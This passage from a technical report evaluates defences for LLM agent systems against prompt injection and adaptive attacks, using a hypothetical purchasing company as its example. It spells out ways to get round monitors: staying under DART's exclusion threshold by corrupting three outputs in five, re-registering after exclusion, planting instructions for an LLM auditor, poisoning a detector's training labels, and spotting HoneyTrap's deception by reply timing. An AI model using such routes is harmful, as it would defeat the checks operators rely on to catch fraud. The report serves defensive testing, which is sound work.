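The company must also measure how many legitimate orders go through. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, an undefended agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks. The share fell to 59% with the detector Model Armor, 58% with MELON and 39% with the Protect AI detector. The search attack still reached an ASR of about 90% against each of them, so these defences greatly reduced the agent's useful work and gave little protection.

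Retries can hide a loss of helpfulness. In Jain and colleagues' competition, a language model judged whether each defender's answers to harmless requests were helpful. The median team passed 96.6% of the time on the first try and 99.1% when allowed up to three. One team rose from 71% to 90%. An employee ordering forty chairs would notice having to ask three times, so the first-try rate is the better measure. Teams with a lower ASR did not tend to give fewer helpful answers, which suggests that the better defenders weren't simply refusing more. The comparison is rough because the helpfulness tests used different tasks and perhaps different versions of the defenders.

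False alarms also add up over a task. One of the message filters described earlier flagged 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack. At 7%, an order that takes ten messages would trigger at least one false alarm 52% of the time, if the alarms are independent. The company should count interrupted orders as well as flagged messages. The test should also include honest offers that resemble attacks, such as a page that asks buyers to use a new account number.

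The system also has to keep working while it is under attack. In the *SIEVE* test, the rewritten attacks raised the ASR by less than two percentage points, but the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 43.8% to 38.4%.

### Replaying the attacks that worked

A successful attack may have been lucky, and the simplest way to check is to replay it. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreak tests, scores each attack on repeated runs and raises the number of runs from one to ten. The ASR can then drop sharply, because attacks that had worked only by chance no longer count. With ASR@k, by contrast, more attempts make success easier. An attack that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten. A report should state which of the two measures it uses.

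Jain and colleagues replayed each of the 62 attacks three times against each model. Each attack was a whole sequence of messages, ending with the one that had succeeded. Success rates varied widely around the averages given earlier, which were 67.2% on the original target and 11.8% on the others.

| Attack first succeeded against | Replayed on Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
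|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 44% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 69% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 5% | 74% |

Attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked just as well on Gemini, but attacks found against Gemini seldom worked on GPT-5.4. Without those successes on Gemini, the success rate on other models would be about 5%. The company can't assume that replacing the model behind its checker will disable the attacks it knows about. The 67.2% also isn't typical of all three models, since 38 of the 62 sequences came from Gemini.

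Replay can show whether an attack is reliable, whether it carries over to another model, and whether a repair stops it, but not whether an attacker would find a way around the repair. In a live campaign, the attacker wrote its fifth message in response to the fourth reply, but a replay sends the same fifth message even if the fourth reply is different, so the attack is static. If the ASR of the saved attacks falls from 70% to 5% after an update, the company may have fixed the vulnerability, or it may have changed the system just enough that the old wording no longer works. Only a new campaign against the updated system can show which of these happened.

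To avoid fitting the defence to its saved attacks, the company could withhold some of them from the people doing the repairs. It should also save the system's responses during replays. Jain and colleagues did not, which limits their ability to rescore the trials under another rule.

### Weaknesses that averages hide

In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, Opus 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate over all 21 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest. The order was different in one scenario, where the defender is a coding assistant that must not reveal an earlier user's password. In another scenario, the defender decides whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker's reply to the reviewers contains invented scores. Jain and colleagues repeated both scenarios with 60 new battles per defender.

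| Defender | All scenarios | Password, first test | Password, repeat | Paper, first test | Paper, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 60% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 7% | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.8% | 7% | 5% | 53% | 43% |

Jain and colleagues chose these scenarios because the first results looked striking. Such results often shrink when someone repeats the test, but these held up, so the opposite weaknesses are probably real. In one battle, Opus refused to share the password and then wrote it out while explaining how to format it.

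Averages over attackers hide just as much. When Gemini defended in the repeat of the paper scenario, the attacker won 15 of 20 battles if it was Gemini, 11 of 20 if it was Opus, and none of 20 if it was GPT-5.4.

An attacker that keeps using one trick may also score well while leaving other techniques untested. Damianakis and Psounis therefore report how many of the 34 techniques in a published classification succeeded at least once. They cite a comparison in which a search that only refined what had worked reached an ASR of 45.5%, while one that only explored reached 40.0% but found 81 distinct vulnerabilities, compared with the first search's 24. The second search is more useful to a company that wants to repair its system.

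The same defense can reduce attacks in some scenarios and have no effect in others. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions telling them to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. Successful attacks fell from 23 of 90 to none in the two scenarios about false authority, but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario. The purchasing company might give such an instruction to its checker, which has to weigh suppliers' claims. Any agent that holds the bank password would need a different defense, tested with a separate set of campaigns.

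## Testing containment and recovery

The ASR measures only how often attacks reach their goal. After a fraud, the purchasing company needs to know how much money it lost before anyone noticed, which page or agent caused the loss, and whether employees could still order paper in the meantime. It also has to expect the same supplier to try again. A resilience test measures how well the system limits damage, keeps working and recovers when an attack succeeds.

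The two kinds of result can rank systems differently. Suppose attackers beat one system in 10% of campaigns and take 20,000 euros each time. They beat another in 30% of campaigns, but the company stops them after 1,500 euros. The average loss per campaign is

ASR@k × average loss per successful campaign,

which is 2,000 euros for the first system and 450 euros for the second.

A resilience test needs to record four times: t₀, when the first harmful action happens; t_d, when a person or program detects it; t_i, when the source can no longer act; and t_r, when the system works normally again and nothing the attacker planted remains in it.

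| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Damage before detection | Losses between t₀ and t_d |
| Time to isolate the source | t_i − t₀ |
| Work completed during the attack | Legitimate tasks finished correctly and on time between t₀ and t_i, out of all those submitted |
| Time to recover | t_r − t_i |
| Success on return | ASR of the same attacker, with its records, against the repaired system |

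Many adaptive tests, including Jain and colleagues' battles, end at the attacker's first success, so they can't provide any of these figures. A resilience test has to let the attacker continue after that.

### Two campaigns by the same supplier

Suppose the coordinator keeps notes on suppliers and reads them before each order. The company handles ten orders per working day. A simulated supplier of overpriced chairs controls its own product page and has 20 attempts.

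The supplier's twelfth page works. It makes the coordinator favour the supplier's chairs and write a false note that a competitor delivers late. Over eight working days the supplier wins four orders, each 1,500 euros above the best honest offer, before an accountant notices. The company stops all automatic purchasing for two days while it looks for the cause, and then suspends the supplier. The false note stays in the coordinator's memory for another five days, during which the coordinator passes over the competitor three times and the company pays 200 euros too much for each order.

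The company then adds a nightly price comparison, has the checker mark claims it can't verify, and saves a daily copy of the coordinator's notes. The tester lets the same attacker return under a new company name, with everything it recorded the first time. The attacker wins an order on its third attempt. The price comparison exposes the fraud a day later, and the company halts only furniture orders, delaying three. The company finds the page within a day and needs one more day to restore the notes.

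| Measure | First campaign | Second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts until the first success | 12 | 3 |
| Damage before detection | 6,000 euros | 1,500 euros |
| Damage after detection | 600 euros | None |
| Time to isolate the source | 10 working days | 2 working days |
| Orders completed correctly and on time | 76 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| Time to recover | 5 working days | 1 working day |

Both campaigns succeeded, so the ASR is the same, but the loss fell from 6,600 to 1,500 euros. The share of orders completed rose only from 76% to 80%, while the number of failed or late orders fell from 24 to 4. A report should give both the share and the count, because the share doesn't reflect how long the disruption lasted.

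The attacker got in after a quarter as many attempts, probably because it already knew which claims had worked. Checking this explanation requires more campaigns and two control groups. Suppose the company runs 30 campaigns of each kind. Returning attackers breach the old system 27 times and the repaired one 18 times, while new attackers breach the repaired system 3 times. The repair helps, but testing it only with new attackers would give an ASR of 10%, even though the supplier that prompted the repair succeeds 60% of the time.

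Kurakin and colleagues' swarm of agents did much better with its library of past successes than without it, which is some evidence that an attacker's records are this valuable. However, the swarm used its library in new scenarios, and nobody repaired the target in between.

### Isolation and recovery in DART

Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026) measured several of these quantities for DART, a system that assigns tasks to agents according to their reputation and records their behaviour on a blockchain. After each task, DART gives the agent an anomaly score based on failure, poor quality, failed verification, a poor match with the task, and lateness. It permanently excludes any agent whose average score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65.

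The test simulated 19 honest agents and 3 hostile ones over 150 rounds. The hostile agents behaved well until round 30 and then corrupted a fixed share of their outputs.

| Share of outputs corrupted | Rounds until isolation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 70% | 11 |
| 60% | 20 |

DART excluded no honest agents and kept 99.3% of the corrupted outputs from reaching later steps. The system completed every task before the attack, 87.6% of tasks in rounds 30 to 64, and 99.8% afterwards. Completion fell despite this containment, presumably because a task remains unfinished when DART blocks its output.

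The 87.6% success rate also includes 14 rounds after DART removed the last attacker. If all the failures happened by round 50 and every round had the same number of tasks, the success rate through round 50 was about 79%.

All three adversaries followed a script. Kumal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker that knows the threshold and stays below it. The weights they publish are enough to work out how one could. An output that fails every check but arrives on time scores about 0.81, and a good one about 0.04. An agent that corrupts three outputs in every five, in a fixed rotation, has an average of

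(3 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.04) / 5 ≈ 0.50,

so DART would never exclude it. Four out of five would give 0.66, just above the threshold. The agent that corrupted 60% of its outputs probably got caught because it chose them at random and sometimes spoiled four out of five. The verification step would still block most of a careful attacker's outputs, and its reputation would fall, but it could go on wasting work.

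The simulation also didn't include an attacker that rejoined after being excluded. Every agent started with a reputation of 0.50, while the most aggressive attacker had fallen to 0.057 by the time DART excluded it. An excluded agent could therefore improve its reputation by registering under a new name, if it could pay the deposit DART requires and nobody recognised it.

Faster isolation can mean more wrongful exclusions. In a separate simulation, lowering the threshold to 0.35 shortened detection to 7.3 rounds, but DART wrongly excluded agents 13.2% of the time. At thresholds of 0.55 or more, it wrongly excluded no agents, but detection took up to 15.7 rounds. Testers should report both the time to isolate an attacker and the number of honest agents the system isolated.

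DART can also check outputs with methods such as test cases and exact answers. The purchasing company has no comparable way to check whether a chair offer is fair, so its detection would probably be slower.

### Finding the source in a chain of delegation

To isolate the source of an attack, a system must first identify it, which is harder without a coordinator. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studied hop-by-hop delegation, in which each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to an agent of its choice, and no agent sees the whole plan.

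One study used teams of four agents, one of them randomly chosen to be malicious, on puzzles that require combining facts held by different agents. With the model gpt-6.1-sol, about 70% of runs on puzzles that the team had solved without an attack reached the malicious agent. All of those runs failed when this agent returned a wrong answer directly or rewrote the task, so the overall failure rate on these puzzles was about 70%.

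Some of the other attacks left the answer correct but were still harmful, so a test that scored only final answers would miss most of their damage. Padding the task with extra text raised input tokens to 7.7 times the normal number. On the smaller model Qwen3.8-27B, an agent that declared itself coordinator made runs take 3.2 times as long. On gpt-6.1-sol, a malicious agent that asked another agent for its stored records of past tasks obtained 94% of the relevant ones.

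The defence is a signed record of every step, which Laws and colleagues call a verified execution trace. Each message an agent sends includes a short fingerprint computed from the previous message, and the sender signs the new message's own fingerprint. If someone later changes or removes an earlier message, the fingerprints no longer match. The signatures add only milliseconds to a task.

An auditor then examines the record in two steps. First, a program checks the signatures and fingerprints. Then a language model reads what each agent received, did and passed on, and identifies the culprit. The second step is necessary because an agent can validly sign a false statement.

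The auditor included the malicious agent among those it blamed in 98% of cases, averaged over 13 kinds of attack. The lowest rate was 83%, for agents that passed on a false intermediate result. For four kinds of attack, the signature check showed only that something went wrong between two agents, so the auditor blamed both. With half credit for blaming both, the average precision was 83%.

Every message in the purchasing system goes to or from the coordinator. Blaming both agents for a broken link would therefore always put the coordinator under suspicion, and suspending them both would stop all purchasing.

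Laws and colleagues recorded the attacks on an undefended system and gave the records to the auditor afterwards, so the attackers could not adapt to the auditor. An attacker that could see the verdicts might learn to write messages that throw suspicion on another agent. It might also learn to plant instructions for the auditor, which is a language model that reads the attacker's text.

The auditor's instructions also state that exactly one agent is an adversary and require it to name one even if no agent looks guilty. The 98% therefore measures how well it picks the culprit after an attack, not how well it detects attacks. If the company ran this auditor on 1,000 orders, only one of which involved an attack, the auditor would accuse an innocent agent at least 999 times. Laws and colleagues intend it for cases where a user already suspects something, so the purchasing company would still need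 another way to tell when something is wrong.

They also assume that malicious agents do not collude. An auditor that may name only one culprit would leave the second member of a pair free to continue. A test with two colluding agents should therefore measure the time until the company has isolated both.

The language model takes about three seconds per audit, so the company could hold each payment until the auditor finishes. The company would then need to let the auditor answer that nobody is guilty, and to measure its false-alarm rate on orders without an attack.

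### Harm that the rules allow

Some defences try to contain an attack in advance by limiting what a misled agent can do. CaMeL sends untrusted content to a model that has no tools, and lets only information that satisfies its policies influence the planning model. Progent checks each tool call against a set of permissions. AgentSys (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, *AGENTSYS*, 2026) starts a separate worker agent to read each tool's output.

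In AgentSys, the main agent must specify which fields should be returned, such as a price and a delivery date, before the tool runs. A worker reads the raw page and returns those fields, and the main agent never receives the page. If the worker proposes a tool call that would change something, a validator compares the call with the user's request. When the validator rejects a call, the system removes suspicious text from the page and restarts the worker, up to a fixed number of times.

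Wen and colleagues compared the three defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. They used AgentDojo's standard attack, which is static.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Progent | 63.4% | 47.0% | 7.2% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. AgentSys completed about 82% of its normal work under attack, compared with 76% for the undefended agent.

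Wen and colleagues then tested AgentSys alone against attackers that knew how it worked. A hand-written injection that tried to add fields to the worker's answer raised the ASR from 0.78% to 1.43%. The search method PAIR raised it to 2.06%. They compare this with an undefended ASR of 30.66%, which comes from the static attack. PAIR would probably have had a higher ASR than that against an undefended agent, so the comparison doesn't show how much AgentSys protects against PAIR.

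The 2.06% is also an average over four simulated workplaces, each counted equally. In the banking workplace, the closest to the payment agent's work, PAIR succeeded 6.94% of the time, compared with 2.78% for the static attack. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and other models may respond differently.

For defences like these, a tester should give the attacker the full rules and reward it for the most harmful outcome the rules permit. The tester can calculate the upper limit of some losses without an attacker. If the bank-transfer tool allows 6,000 euros per order, the company handles ten orders a day and nobody reviews them until the evening, the rules permit a loss of 60,000 euros before anyone looks. An adaptive campaign can then show how much of that amount an attacker can steal, for instance by splitting a large fraud into several orders below the cap.

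The design of AgentSys suggests two attacks to test. A field such as the product's name can contain any text, so an attacker can still use it to send instructions to the main agent. The validator checks only the workers' tool calls, so it would not stop the main agent from acting on those instructions. An attacker could also win the order without any instructions by putting a false date in the delivery date field.

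An attacker can also target the restart procedure. A supplier that only wants to stop purchasing could write pages that the validator keeps rejecting until the worker stops retrying. If the test defined success as theft, this would count as a failed attack in the ASR, but the company would notice that its orders no longer go through.

### Misleading a defence that learns

A company can use a first campaign to train its detector for the second, but the attacker may influence what the detector learns. *GRAD* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that turns an agent's recorded operations into a graph and estimates the risk of an attack. The detector targets harmful plans that an attacker has split into innocent-looking steps, and false information that an agent stores and uses later, like the note about the competitor.

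For each new set of labelled examples, GRAD trains a small module on a frozen copy of the detector and leaves the earlier modules unchanged. When a new case arrives, GRAD picks the module whose training examples were most similar to it in the types and number of operations. After a series of different tasks, this method was 13 percentage points more accurate than a detector retrained on a mixture of new and old examples, and it forgot much less of what it had learned.

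GRAD's performance depends heavily on the data. On attacks split into steps, it rated a randomly chosen attack riskier than a randomly chosen harmless case 97% of the time. It also did about five percentage points better there than a simpler detector that reads the operations in order. But when Song and colleagues tried both detectors on 47 newly generated base cases, GRAD did six points worse. On one set of tool-use tasks, GRAD caught 83% of attacks but also flagged 58% of the harmless cases.

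Song and colleagues assume GRAD's training labels are trustworthy. In the purchasing system, the labels would come from the company's findings, so any unnoticed fraud would be labeled a harmless order. The detector would then learn to accept similar frauds, and an attacker could encourage this by starting with small overcharges that nobody checks.

The two-campaign test can measure this effect. After the first campaign, the tester trains one copy of the detector on the labels the company assigned and another on the correct labels. If the returning attacker does better against the copy trained on the company's labels, the difference comes from wrong labels. The tester should also count false alarms, since an attacker could try to make its hostile pages resemble honest offers so that the honest offers look suspicious.

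The choice of module depends on the types and number of operations, which an attacker may be able to change by adding harmless steps to a task. A campaign could also test whether this padding sends an attack to a module that was not trained on attacks of that kind.

### Recognising a deception

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses deception against attackers who try to jailbreak a model over several turns. One agent delays its replies and keeps them vague, another gives answers that look helpful but are useless, a third records the attacker's methods, and a fourth coordinates the others. The aim is to waste the attacker's time and money.

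On GPT-4, the attacks succeeded against the defence in 5.7% of cases on average, compared with 11.8% for the best of four other defences. Li and colleagues also report a mislead success rate of 59%, compared with 27.6% for the best alternative. Language models calculated this rate by judging whether the defence's replies were misleading, so it doesn't show that any attacker believed them.

The main test used 100 attack conversations prepared in advance. Li and colleagues also report an "adaptive" test, with success rates between 2% and 17%, but they built those attacks beforehand too, by applying four known strategies to a list of questions. Both sets of attacks are static in the sense used here. A scripted attacker can't become suspicious and give up, so the extra tokens it uses are a poor estimate of how much extra effort the deception would demand of a real attacker.

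An attacker might not find it difficult to recognise the deception. It can ask for something it already knows and check the answer. It can also time the replies, because HoneyTrap waits longer as an attack becomes more sophisticated. The delay therefore reveals something like a detector score, and the attacker could rewrite a message until the reply comes quickly.

In a suitable test, the tester would tell half the attackers that the target may be deceiving them, and let all of them stop or change their approach at any time. The tester would record how many attempts each attacker wastes after the deception begins, how many attackers recognise it, and how often they succeed afterwards. The attackers who recognised it should then return for a second campaign. If they recognise it immediately in the second campaign, the defence delays each attacker only once.

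Fake order confirmations could also harm honest suppliers, because a firm the company wrongly suspected could build forty chairs that nobody wants. Li and colleagues found that answers in 100 harmless conversations remained helpful, with average scores between 7.1 and 8.4 on four models, but a misleading answer in a chat does less harm than a false order.

### What official guidance asks for

Public guidance on agents is more specific about attacks than about recovery. In a January 2025 post on agent hijacking, CAISI advises testers to adapt their attacks to the system, report results for each task and allow repeated attempts, but it does not cover what happens after an attack succeeds. NIST's general guidance on cyber resilience covers how to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks, but NIST wrote it for computer systems of all kinds. NIST's catalogue of security controls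 includes incident handling and system recovery, and in August 2025 NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI, with separate versions for single-agent and multi-agent systems.

Banks offer a precedent for testing all of this together. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, supervisors select financial firms that must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. The testers study the attackers a particular bank is likely to face and imitate them against its live systems over several weeks. Most of the bank's defenders don't know about the test, so it also measures how they detect and respond to an attack. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the attack together.

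The purchasing company could copy most of this method, including the secrecy and the joint review. But three years between tests is far too long for a system whose models and tools may change every few months.

### Test copies, live exercises and retesting

Most campaigns should run on an isolated copy of the purchasing system, with a simulated bank, a copy of the supplier register, and web pages that only the test can reach. The tester resets this environment before each campaign, except in the returning-attacker test, where the company's repairs and records must remain. The attacking model also needs strict limits on its network access, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated.

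Measuring how long an accountant takes to notice a strange price requires a live exercise, because a copy can't show this. The company could ask a supplier to make an overpriced offer and agree to return the money. A few managers would know about the exercise and could stop it at any time.

A new model or tool can invalidate earlier results. AgentSys, for example, uses a language model to separate tools that only read from tools that change something, and its validator checks only the tools that change something. If the model misclassifies a new tool as read-only, the validator won't check it. In a system like DART, an agent that switches to a new model would keep the old model's reputation.

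If each campaign is as long as one of Jain and colleagues' battles, 36 campaigns take about 4.2 million tokens and four hours. Testing three attackers on four goals, with 36 campaigns for each combination, would take about 50 million tokens and, if the campaigns run one after another, two days. The real figures would be higher because the purchasing system has four agents, and defences can raise them much further. On AgentDojo, AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and CaMeL used more than seven times as many.

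The company can save computation and staff time by matching the test to the change. After a small change in an agent's instructions, it could replay its saved attacks and run a few new campaigns against that agent. A new model, tool or permission calls for the full set of tests, including those with returning attackers. A live exercise once or twice a year would take little computation but several days of staff time, because someone has to trace the fraud, correct the orders and check what the agents have stored.
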